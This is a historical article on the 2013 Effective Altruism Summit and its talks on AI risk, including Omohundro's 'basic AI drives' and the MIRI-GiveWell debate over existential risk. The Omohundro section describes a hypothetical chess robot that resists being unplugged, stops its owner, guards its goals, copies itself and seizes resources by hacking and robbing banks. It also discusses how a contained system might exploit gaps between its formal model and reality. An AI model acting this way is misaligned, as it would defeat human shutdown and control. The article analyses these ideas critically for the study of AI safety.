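# The 2013 Effective Altruism Summit and its talks on AI and existential risk

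## Who met in Oakland in 2013, and how the week was run

The Effective Altruism Summit was a residential meeting held in Oakland, California, from 30 June to 6 July 2013. Leverage Research, a small and unconventional research group, organised it and packed the guests into its large house. They came from charity evaluators, groups that ask people to pledge part of their income, an animal advocacy project, a rationality training centre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the dangers of highly capable AI. The movement had been called effective altruism for about a year and a half. A second Summit followed in 2014, and from 2015 the series was called Effective Altruism Global.

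### Effective altruism in mid-2013

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, and the movement around that project. Much of its moral force comes from "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Almost anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would feel obliged to wade in, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can prevent extreme suffering abroad with little sacrifice have the same duty. Effective altruists added that donors should compare charities, because some achieve far more per pound than others.

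The name "effective altruism" came from a vote in 2011, when two Oxford groups wanted a legal umbrella so that they could pay staff, and 17 people chose to call it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the umbrella was never meant to have a public face, but the phrase caught on. Holly Morgan wrote in *Effective Altruism Summit*, her series of blog posts from the week in Oakland, that the movement had nearly been called "rational altruism", which she thought sounded pretentious.

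The movement still had little public presence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*, it got a Wikipedia article in March 2013, a domain name in April and a TED talk by Singer in May. A shared blog, open only to invited writers, appeared around five days before the Summit.

Effective altruists compare their options by expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … A donation certain to save one life has an expected value of one life. A donation with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of ten lives, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Whether the second donation really is ten times better depends on how much one trusts the probability estimate, which in practice is often a guess.

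Arguments about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, depend most on such guesses. *The Centre for Effective Altruism's Weekend Away in Wales*, published by The Life You Can Save, is Morgan's report of hearing the case for and against at a Welsh castle after the Summit. The speaker for reducing extinction risk argued that most of the value people can affect lies in the future, and that preventing extinction could amount to saving trillions of lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk would be worth the effort. The speaker for global poverty challenged the others to name anything as cost-effective and as proven as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Both positions had supporters at the Oakland house.

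### The groups in the house

Morgan was due to give a talk across the bay two days before the Summit opened. According to the notice for the talk, *San Francisco* (2013), the movement was based in the Bay Area and Oxford.

The Oxford side came under the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had launched four charities. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young started in November 2009, is a society of people who pledge a substantial part of their income. Ord had calculated that a professor who kept living like a student could, over a career, pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness at about £24 each. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Ben Todd began in 2011, advises people on careers that do good and is named after roughly the number of hours in a working life. The Life You Can Save, whose managing director was Morgan, encourages giving to charities that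 fight extreme poverty and shares its name with a book by Singer. Effective Animal Activism, which grew out of 80,000 Hours, looked for the most effective ways to help animals and later became Animal Charity Evaluators.

GiveWell was older than any of these. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked in finance, founded it in 2007 after they and some colleagues tried to research where to donate and found that good data often did not exist. It studies charities in depth and publishes a short list of recommended charities, which at the time worked on global health and poverty.

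MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Its aim was to create "Friendly AI", meaning a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2013), presented the institute as effective altruist from the start in *Greetings from the Executive Director*, a newsletter he sent just after the Summit. He wrote that it was founded on the premise that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good. *When Did EA Start?*, a later history of the movement's beginnings, gives a different account, in which the institute was not recognisably effective altruist at first and only later became so. The second account is easier to believe, because the newsletter was also a fundraising letter and the effective altruism movement did not exist in 2000.

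MIRI created the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on noticing one's own biases and acting on one's better judgement. Muehlhauser explained that MIRI did this partly because the spread of rationality would influence the context in which people build powerful AIs. Both organisations had close ties to LessWrong, a group blog about clear thinking whose readers also tended to worry about AI. Morgan met many people at the Summit who had found effective altruism through LessWrong. She also noticed that many guests came from technology start-ups, whereas the Welsh weekend drew philosophers. Much of the audience was therefore already familiar with the idea of dangerous AI.

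### Leverage Research and its reasons for hosting

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in January 2011. By its own account, it planned to hire the most ambitious and thoughtful people it could find, put them in one place and let them choose their own work, however hard the problem. In its first years the group looked into meditation techniques, sleep and ways of raising human intelligence. It also considered artificial general intelligence as a research focus but dropped it as too risky.

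In the discussion under *Introducing Leverage Research*, an early post on LessWrong, Muehlhauser welcomed another organisation working on existential risk and rationality training but listed his doubts. The main one concerned Connection Theory, a theory of human belief and action that Anders had devised in 2008. Muehlhauser objected that the work cited almost no cognitive science and seemed to rest on folk psychology and personal anecdote. Anders replied that he believed the theory was false and cared about whether it was useful. He added that only two or three of Leverage's more than twenty members shared his views on method.

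The Summit was Leverage's second attempt to bring the movement together. The first was The High Impact Network (THINK), launched in August 2012 to start local groups and give them ready-made presentations and exercises. At its launch, 20 meetups were preparing to start and organisers were discussing another 30, according to *The High Impact Network (THINK)*. The EA Forum's *THINK* puts the network's peak at around 25 volunteers and a dozen American campuses.

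It is slightly unclear how far THINK belonged to Leverage. *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (WeAreNow, 2012), a post by a pseudonymous organiser, had announced the project on a utilitarian forum that June. One reader worried that LessWrong's members would dominate the network and scare off newcomers who didn't think existential risk was the best focus. The organiser replied that this had not been a problem and that Leverage would not be directly involved. Anders has since described THINK as something Leverage did. His version is probably closer to the truth, because the organiser also confirmed that Mark Lee, whom another reader took to be a Leverage employee, was working on the project.

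Anders gave that account in 2021, in a long public conversation with CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon (*Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon's Oct 23*). He had wanted THINK to get CFAR, The Life You Can Save, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Leverage working together. He said THINK had not managed this, "But then the EA Summit did." He had once sought even closer unity, applying to be MIRI's research director and, in 2012, suggesting to MacAskill that Leverage and Giving What We Can merge. In Salamon's simpler account of the thinking behind the Summit, the groups all agreed in the abstract that cooperation was good, but the idea had little substance, and somebody at Leverage decided that a week stuck in one house would help.

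Leverage Research has also said that it did its movement-building partly for the direct good it might do, partly to help effective altruism grow, and partly to find people to hire. It had little to gain by inventing the last reason, especially given its later quarrels with other groups over recruitment, and the three reasons are compatible.

Only one of Anders's explanations dates from 2013. When CFAR asked why he had put its training on the programme, he answered that rationality was "an essential part of effective altruism". He said many of CFAR's tools could each raise a person's effectiveness by 10% or more, and that if every guest went home with one new tool, the expected impact of the whole movement would rise significantly. This expected value argument works only if the 10% figure is right, and Anders offered no measurement to support that figure.

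### Dates, place and headcount

The sources disagree about how many people came. Morgan wrote during the event that she was living with 75 other effective altruists, or 76 people in all. Muehlhauser gave the number as "60+" in the newsletter of 11 July, which he probably would not have done if he had known of 76. Eight years later, Salamon remembered about 50 people and Anders about 60. Morgan's figure is the earliest and most exact, but it may well cover everyone living in the house, perhaps including hosts and helpers whom Muehlhauser left out.

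Muehlhauser wrote that the Summit was in Oakland, but the title of the event's website, as cited by Timelines Wiki, had "San Francisco". Muehlhauser is the better source, because his organisation presented at the Summit and had just moved to Berkeley, next door to Oakland. San Francisco was an obvious choice for a website addressed to guests from overseas, who were more likely to have heard of it. The Summit ran from Sunday 30 June to Saturday 6 July.

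Leverage tried to balance the invitations across the movement's causes and flew in several people from the United Kingdom. Ben Landau-Taylor wrote in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), a call for applications to the following year's event, that leaders and members of all the major organisations had attended. Anders, however, thought that some people with ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism came but that its main figures, who had been invited, did not. He did not believe that Ord was there.

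### The programme

Morgan's posts are the fullest account of the week, though she does not claim they are complete. She divided the days roughly into "effective altruism days" and "rationality days".

Sunday began with icebreakers. Eight organisations then introduced themselves: the Centre for Effective Altruism's four charities, THINK, CFAR, MIRI and Leverage. Morgan's list does not include GiveWell, though Karnofsky spoke two days later. In the evening Singer spoke over Skype about building a movement. Two of the three lessons Morgan took from him were to present the ideas accessibly, remembering that newcomers do not think like effective altruists, and to avoid infighting.

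The remaining lesson concerned the logic of Singer's drowning child argument. Critics often reply that much aid fails. According to Morgan, Singer answers that the argument needs only one charity of proven effectiveness, because one gives the reader a way to save the child. Morgan thought GiveWell's work on the Against Malaria Foundation had settled the matter. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it favours causes with measurable results and does little to support an organisation like MIRI, which could not point to a count of lives saved.

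CFAR taught on Monday, and that evening the investor Peter Thiel came to speak about technological progress.

Tuesday opened with sessions on the ideas that distinguish effective altruism. Morgan slept through them, but she told her readers which concepts to look up, including expected value, replaceability and multipliers. Replaceability is the idea that taking a job adds only the difference between your work and that of whoever would otherwise have had it. An example of a multiplier is a pound spent persuading other people to give, which brings in several more.

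She was awake for the talk on assessing evidence by Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had helped to found CFAR. Critch asked for a show of hands on three topics. Bayesian updating got about 12 hands, scientific evidence 7 and arguments 6, so he spent 30 minutes on the first and 15 on each of the others. Bayesian updating is a rule for how much to change your mind when you get new evidence. You multiply the odds you gave the claim beforehand by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. For example, if you give a claim one chance in five (odds of 1 to 4) and then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true, your odds should move to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

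Rob Wiblin then spoke on cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as poverty, animal welfare and extinction, and not only the charities within one of them. Morgan admired his version of the old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Wiblin said the keys are probably somewhere else, but the lamppost can still be the place to start. She does not explain the line, but the natural reading is that the best cause is unlikely to be the one with the best data, though well-measured causes may be a sensible first step. Wiblin also asked the room why it might be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on prioritisation, and had people vote on which of the suggested reasons were serious. Morgan liked the voting method but did not record the result. Karnofsky spoke about GiveWell the same day, and the evening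 was spent drinking and singing.

CFAR also ran Wednesday and Thursday, for a total of three days and 11 sessions. Morgan describes Wednesday's exercise, Comfort Zone Expansion, most vividly. The guests chose activities suited to them, warmed up with improvisation games and listened to stories of earlier outings. Then they spread out through a city-centre shopping mall to do things that embarrassed them. One taught a stranger chess. Another offered to scratch people's new phones for a fee, so the owners could stop dreading the first scratch. Morgan talked to about ten strangers but never got as far as asking any of them to take the giving pledge, and she lost $80 to salespeople. Other sessions dealt with procrastination and with rehearsing a new habit until it becomes automatic. She was delighted with CFAR, but she was writing mid-course, too early to know whether any of the effects would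 last.

She also says the group climbed a hill on the evening of Day 4 to watch the Fourth of July fireworks. Day 4 was 3 July, so either she was off by a day or a nearby town held its display early.

None of her posts describes Friday. On Saturday, the last day, Morgan slept through every session, stayed up for the party and caught an eight o'clock flight to Vancouver. Instead of describing the sessions, she listed what she was taking home, including optimism about the groups working together, followed by a wish to put more effort into preventing conflicts between people in the movement. Other guests left only brief remarks. Two who commented on Landau-Taylor's announcement said they had loved the week, and one of them had already taken a CFAR workshop.

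These gaps matter for the history of AI risk because Thiel's is the only talk on technology that Morgan places on a particular day. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave a keynote by video link, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and MIRI also gave talks. These most likely took place on Friday and Saturday, although Morgan's account of Tuesday is patchy enough that one or two could have happened then.

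## What was said about technology and AI, and which recordings survive

Only two of the talks on technology and AI are known to survive in any form beyond a listener's notes. Thiel Talks (2021), an anonymous podcast that collects recordings of Peter Thiel, has 55 minutes of audio of his Summit keynote. Steve Omohundro's website has an abstract of his talk and a link to the slides.

Video may also survive. In a January 2023 comment on *When Did EA Start?*, John Maxwell linked to "videos from the first EA Summit in 2013". He did not list them, so they could include any of the talks. No recording of MIRI's presentation has turned up elsewhere.

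*Effective Altruism Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2013), on Omohundro's website, dates his talk to Tuesday, 2 July. Morgan does not mention him, but she deliberately left the content of that day for other guests to write up, so her silence does not imply that he spoke on the Friday or Saturday. His list of talks, Self-Aware Systems, links to video of some of his other lectures but not of this one.

| Speaker | Date in 2013 | What survives |
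|---|---|---|
| Peter Singer, by Skype | 30 June | Morgan's notes |
| MIRI, introducing itself | 30 June | A mention by Morgan |
| Peter Thiel | 1 July | 55 minutes of audio; Morgan's notes |
| Steve Omohundro | 2 July | Abstract and a link to slides |
| Andrew Critch | 2 July | Morgan's notes, mostly on how he ran the session |
| Rob Wiblin | 2 July | Morgan's notes |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2 July | Morgan's notes, on how he took questions |
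| Jaan Tallinn, by video link | Unknown | Nothing certain |
| MIRI's presentation | Unknown | One line in Muehlhauser's newsletter |

### Thiel on new technology

Thiel co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Morgan noted that Thiel had funded some of the groups at the Summit. He was an early funder of MIRI and supported Leverage for years. He also knew the argument about AI. According to The New Atlantis, he shared a panel with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at a 2009 conference about the Singularity, the hypothesised point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

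In Oakland he spoke about technology in general. According to Morgan, he argued that the world needs technological progress more than globalisation. He described progress as inventing new technologies, or going "from 0 to 1", and globalisation as copying useful ones that already exist, or going "from 1 to many".

Thiel's thesis was awkward for part of his audience. Handing out bed nets is going from 1 to many, and GiveWell recommended it because the evidence was good. Even if Thiel was right about the world as a whole, he could be wrong about how a particular donor should spend their next pound, since a cheap, proven net may do more good than a small contribution to research that someone else would have funded anyway.

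Morgan asked Thiel why technological progress is a good thing. She thought it probably was, but noted that it had also put an unprecedented number of animals into factory farms. Thiel replied that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including the developing world. Morgan found this interesting and asked her readers what they thought. As she reports it, Thiel said which people would benefit but did not address animals or whether progress is good in the first place.

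Her post doesn't mention AI or catastrophe, but it is only a few sentences long, and Thiel could have discussed both in a 55-minute talk. The audio could also be from the 2014 Summit, where Thiel spoke again. The phrase "0 to 1" doesn't identify the year, because he published *Zero to One* in September 2014 and could easily have used the phrase at either event. Morgan's question about factory farming is a better test, if the recording includes the questions.

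### The basic AI drives

Omohundro, who spoke the next day, addressed a doubt similar to Morgan's. He wrote in his abstract that intelligent technologies could have "a hugely positive impact or an unexpectedly negative impact", depending on their design. He planned to explain the "basic rational drives" behind them and how to promote the good effects and prevent the bad ones.

The abstract is three sentences long, but Omohundro had put the full argument on his blog that February, in extracts from a forthcoming paper. He used the same central example, a chess-playing robot, in a keynote at Oxford in December 2012 and again in the slides for a March 2014 talk with a very similar title. The Summit talk, given between those two, very probably made much the same argument, though he may have changed the emphasis for an audience of altruists.

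In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) starts with a robot that has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The robot's score depends only on how many games of chess it wins against good players. It takes whichever action has the highest expected score, just as effective altruists compare donations by expected value.

The first consequence is self-protection. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to resist the remedy people often propose for a misbehaving robot, "We can always unplug it!" Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 10,000 games over its working life and sees a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts. Disabling the switch is then worth 100 games, and the robot will do it if the effort loses it fewer than 100. If it expects its owner to keep trying to switch it off, stopping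 the owner permanently may score higher still. The robot would do this without being told to value its survival or dislike people, because its designers left harm to people out of the score.

The robot would protect its goal for similar reasons. If someone made it care about checkers as well, the future would contain less chess, which is a loss by its current goal. It would also have a reason to keep copies of itself in different places, since damage is usually local. Omohundro thought it would still guard the original, because it could be surer of its own commitment to chess than of a copy's.

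The robot would also try to acquire resources. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Getting resources early is better, because the robot can use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

The robot would also use its resources more efficiently. A better search algorithm takes resources to develop once, then helps in every later game. Omohundro added that a system should shift resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. Eventually the robot would redesign itself. To do that safely, it would need an accurate model of its own design, and it would try to repair any irrationality it found.

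Omohundro called these aims "drives" because, like hunger, they operate unless something explicitly contradicts them. He allowed some exceptions, saying that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and a defeated one might give up part of its goals to avoid destruction. Without social goals to balance the drives, he expected the chess robot to behave "like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

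How far this applies to real machines depends on how closely they resemble the robot. Omohundro conceded that none could match it exactly. In *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2014) writes that a fully rational choice over N steps takes roughly N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations, where S is the number of things the system might sense at each step and A the number of things it might do. With ten of each and ten steps, that is 10²¹ operations. But he argued that approximately rational systems have the same drives, and that designers would keep building systems closer to the ideal. The journal version of his paper, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, attributes this to military and economic pressure. Missile defence and high-frequency trading, for instance, leave no time for a human to decide.

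Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, disputes Omohundro's argument, which it interprets as the claim that existing kinds of AI are goal-seeking systems for which the end always justifies the means. Even sympathetic researchers treated the idea as unproven in 2013. In his slides from that year, *What if we succeed*, Sandberg called it the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky hypothesis" and summarized it as the claim that generic motivations are unfriendly.

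The example is somewhat slanted towards its conclusion. A robot built to win as many chess games as possible can always use more money and time, but one built to win a single game this afternoon would gain little from robbing a bank. The reasoning is sound for a system that plans far ahead towards a goal it can never finish. The example doesn't show whether people would build such systems, or whether they would leave out the terms that restrain them.

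### Omohundro's proposals for safe design

Omohundro wanted machines to have cooperative goals and also to be constrained by laws and enforcement, much as human societies rely on both conscience and police. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) and its companion posts describe his technical proposals, which begin with mathematical proof. Engineers would write a formal model of the hardware and software and then prove that the program can never break certain rules. An early system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions and limit its self-improvement so that these rules stay in force. This would block the drives directly. For example, a robot that provably cannot acquire more computers would not break into any, even if doing so would raise its score.

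Omohundro acknowledged that a theorem is only as good as the model behind it. A system with a reason to escape its limits would look for places where the model and the physical world differ. Cryptographers already knew of this problem. Researchers had shown that one virtual machine could extract a decryption key from another, supposedly separate one on the same computer by watching traces in a shared cache. Omohundro therefore wanted systems that are also designed to "want" to obey their constraints. That would not be enough by itself, because a machine might understand a rule differently than we do. No proof gives certainty outside a purely digital setting, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, so the best he hoped for there was a strict limit on the probability of failure.

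These methods suit a confined machine. He thought extending them to machines that act freely in the world would probably require the help of intelligent machines, which is circular. His solution was the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", which he compared to the wooden frame that ancient builders used to support a stone arch until it could stand on its own. Engineers would first build weak systems that are provably safe, then use them to help model human values and prove the safety of a stronger, less restricted generation, which would help with the next.

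He also considered harmful systems that other people might build, and sorted them into seven types, from "sloppy" ones that are well-intentioned but badly designed to "sadoprolific" ones that create other systems in order to thwart them. Society could prevent such systems from being built, stop them early or fight them once they had gained resources, but they are far easier to stop at the start. He accepted that early detection suggests pervasive surveillance, and hoped that intelligent systems could monitor for precisely defined dangers while provably keeping everything else private.

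The hardest problem for the plan is competition. Omohundro wrote that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones just to keep up, because harmful ones operate without limits. He also believed that military and commercial rivalry was driving the field. A builder who follows the scaffolding strategy gives up speed and power in that competition, and the plan works only if most powerful builders follow it or somebody can restrain the rest.

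### What MIRI was working on

The drive to self-improvement leads to the intelligence explosion, the idea at the centre of MIRI's thinking. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, quotes the classic statement of it by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. Through its Friendly AI research, MIRI tried to ensure that this condition would be met.

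It is not known who spoke for MIRI at the Summit or what they said. Muehlhauser wrote only that MIRI had "recently presented" there, and he may have meant just Sunday's introduction. Yudkowsky was probably present, since in *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014) he tells Karnofsky that most of what he knows about Karnofsky's views on the subject comes from the Summit.

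MIRI's work at the time is much better documented. Early in 2013 it moved from building a movement to doing research, and by July it had released six papers, held two workshops and begun a third. It was also trying to raise $200,000, which donors would match, partly to recruit mathematicians for a Friendly AI team. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from that October, a speaker who is evidently Muehlhauser says he came to favour technical work over strategy because nobody else was going to start on it and because he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing it.

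One of the new papers, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, deals with a difficulty that Omohundro's scaffolding could also run into. An AI might build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor also acts on proofs, so the first AI has to be sure that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same formal system, the first AI must trust that system's proofs in general. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

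The simplest way around the obstacle is for each AI to trust only successors that reason in a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical solutions in some settings. They did not settle how a self-modifying AI should make decisions when it has only probabilities, as is normal in the real world.

Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues wrote another paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. They showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate safely by proving facts about each other. In earlier versions, two programs that behaved identically could fail to recognise each other if their code differed. Both papers concern idealised agents that reason by proof, and it was an open question how far the results would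 apply to the AI that people actually built.

### MIRI's case for Friendly AI research

MIRI had made its case to effective altruists in writing a few weeks before the Summit. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), a post by Muehlhauser dated 5 June, is the best evidence of what the institute wanted this audience to believe, though it is not a record of the talk. He offered it as a sketch for others to criticise. A footnote contains a five-step version suggested by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who did not necessarily endorse it:

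1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future depends on how machine intelligence develops far more than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

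Beckstead's doctoral dissertation supports the first step with much the same argument about the value of the future that Morgan heard in Wales. He applied it to anything that even slightly changes humanity's course over the billions or trillions of years it could survive. The argument assumes, among other things, that one should be neutral about risk, treating a tiny chance of an enormous gain as equal to a certain gain of the same expected value.

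Beckstead's argument does not automatically favour preventing extinction, because he thought a small lasting improvement in values or social norms might be much easier to achieve. The argument does not rule out ordinary charity either. Muehlhauser gave the example of curing iodine deficiency in India, which could conceivably produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, though he did not think this likely.

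Muehlhauser based the second step on his belief that superintelligent machines are probably inevitable unless a global catastrophe halts science first. He argued that once they exist, their values could override every other trend. He compared the situation to launching a probe towards distant solar systems that the expansion of the universe will soon put out of reach. What people do on Earth will matter there only if it changes what is in the probe.

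By the same reasoning, he wrote that speeding up development is worth less than reducing existential risk and might increase that risk. This conflicts with the case Thiel made at the Summit a few weeks later, at least where the new technology is powerful AI.

Muehlhauser thought the fourth step was the most dubious and least explored. He listed some alternatives to Friendly AI research, including research on AI strategy, better technological forecasting, improving science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality.

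The enormous value of the future, V, gives no reason to choose one item on that list over another, which is a more basic problem than the list's length. If a donation to Friendly AI research raises the chance of a good outcome by a, its expected value is a × V. If the same donation to forecasting raises the chance by b, its expected value is b × V. Friendly AI research is the better choice only if a is larger than b. The trillions of years in the first step therefore don't affect the choice, which depends on two very small probabilities that nobody had measured. There was also reason to fear that a might be negative, since some insights into how an AI can safely improve itself would also help people building one with little care for safety.

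Muehlhauser argued for starting early because he worried that powerful people would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to finish the mathematics in time. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that MIRI should ever build a Friendly AI itself, and the two had compromised on a mission statement under which it would do so only "as necessary". His worry about time is a good argument for having somebody work on Friendly AI in 2013, when hardly anyone did. It is a weaker argument for the fourth step, because forecasting and strategy research were also neglected and would have been useful whatever kind of AI came first.

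## The argument between MIRI and GiveWell over existential risk

Three years before the Summit, GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name at the time) was not a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky gave his full reasons in 2012, and the argument that followed lasted through the Summit and into 2014.

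### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

GiveWell's readers kept asking it to evaluate the institute, so Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it.

Karnofsky argued first that even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had designed a goal for a vastly superhuman AI, believed its safety argument was airtight and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. He still put the chance that switching the AI on would lead to disaster at more than 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might leave something out, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world. The institute's own reasoning implied that a small error could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory beforehand. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure.

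His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays that action and the reasoning behind it, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually leave out the instruction to act. A very capable tool might then help people so much with the Friendliness problem that any earlier work on it would be wasted. He complained that Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives assumed that an AI would have goals. That is a fair criticism of the paper's chess robot, which has the goal of winning only because Omohundro stipulated it.

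Readers answered Karnofsky in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One argued that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. Another pointed out that the most useful plans would be too complicated to understand, so a person who followed them faithfully could take over the world without knowing it. The most practical reply came from a systems administrator who routinely writes programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, lets them act with as little human input as possible. This is a strong point because it identifies an ordinary reason for people to turn tools into agents. Karnofsky had considered a related worry, that people would build agents to win a race for power, and thought security measures were the remedy.

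Karnofsky also wrote that the institute had several traits of ineffective organisations, and that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving it more. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this answer in the institute's favour. He also called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, so he objected mainly to the institute and its theory.

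### Karnofsky at the Summit

Morgan recorded that Karnofsky, after his talk in Oakland, numbered the raised hands, took those questions in order and then invited a new batch, so that nobody had to wait with a hand up. Nevin Freeman, apparently the host, closed by listing three ways the audience could help him.

Someone at the Summit, quite possibly in that session, asked Karnofsky about existential risk. Yudkowsky later recalled Karnofsky answering that astronomical stakes can feel like an excuse not to evaluate charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Karnofsky agreed that he had said something like that. Yudkowsky said the answer had rather shocked him.

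In a conversation on 16 January 2014, which Muehlhauser and colleagues recorded, Yudkowsky said he knew Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk mostly from the Summit. He had no reason to flatter the event, so his remark is good evidence that views passed from one organisation to another during the week. It is also a little surprising, because he had publicly answered Karnofsky's 2012 critique. Yudkowsky realised only during the January conversation that he should have been searching for "global catastrophic risk", the term Karnofsky used in his writing.

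The Summit answer was also incomplete. In January Karnofsky called existential risks "a great opportunity" and said they had nowhere near enough funding.

### Global catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide damage, whether or not humanity could recover. Karnofsky thought this was the right thing to worry about and that distinguishing it sharply from existential risk was unimportant.

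Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "existential risk". In his own summary, included in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky says he had taken the term to mean events that wipe out humanity more or less immediately. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used a broader sense, which includes a civilisation that survives but never settles space.

Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human power over the environment, which was flat for most of history and then climbed steeply from the Industrial Revolution. He said that nobody really knew why growth had taken off, so an unprecedented disaster might destroy some ingredient of it that people don't understand, and growth might never resume. He therefore thought it rather silly to sort disasters by whether one can imagine them killing everyone.

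Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of cutting off humanity's future differs from one with a 1% chance by a factor of 90. The expected loss from a disaster is p × q × V, where p is the chance that it happens, q is the chance that it cuts off humanity's future if it does, and V is the value of that future. If two disasters each have a 2% chance of happening, and q is 90% for one and 1% for the other, the expected losses are 0.018V and 0.0002V. Halving the chance of the deadlier disaster reduces the expected loss by 0.009V, compared with 0.0001V for the milder one.

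Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone knew the inputs well enough to use it. The likelihood of each disaster matters too. If the milder one had a 45% chance of happening and the deadlier one 0.5%, the expected loss from each would be 0.0045V. He also thought that q was small for most of the risks people discuss. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a thin slice for extinction, and Yudkowsky did not object to them. If one slice is 3% and the other 1%, they differ only by a factor of 3, and estimates this rough could easily be off by that much.

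So the distinction matters a great deal if some risk has a very high q, and much less otherwise. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed AI's q was very high, because they expected a global catastrophe if people built smarter-than-human AI before learning how to make it Friendly.

Yudkowsky also thought AI could break with present trends. He drew a path that forks into "business as usual" and "something weird happens". People usually see new products coming, because they start out expensive and spread as the price falls, but self-improving AI might arrive without that warning. He thought the events that could ruin the future and those that could secure it were probably both on the weird branch, where steady economic growth offers little protection. Karnofsky agreed that progress would come in jumps and that one of them would probably be advanced AI, but he doubted that anyone could say enough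 about the jumps to plan for them.

### Planning for the future or simply doing good

Karnofsky said that people had a really bad record of visualising where everything was going and a really good record of doing good things. Richer and healthier societies give more people the freedom to work on odd problems, and he cited GiveWell and MIRI as examples. Bed nets might therefore help the far future in ways nobody could trace.

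Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary good works had a good record, but they worried that economic growth would speed up AI more than it sped up safety research. They reasoned that many teams can work on AI at once, while Friendly AI research has to be done in sequence. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is 40 years away at current funding and the safety theory needs 30 years of consecutive work. If extra money halves the time to AI but doesn't shorten the safety work, AI arrives ten years before the theory is finished. They were rightly much less sure of this argument than of the intelligence explosion, because the argument depends on how well each kind of research can be divided up.

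Karnofsky replied that faster progress leaves less time for "the bad guys to get lucky", provided that more people work on reducing dangers than on creating them. Yudkowsky thought faster progress would make the first big accident worse and leave less time to prepare for the next. Karnofsky found this interesting and said he would think about it.

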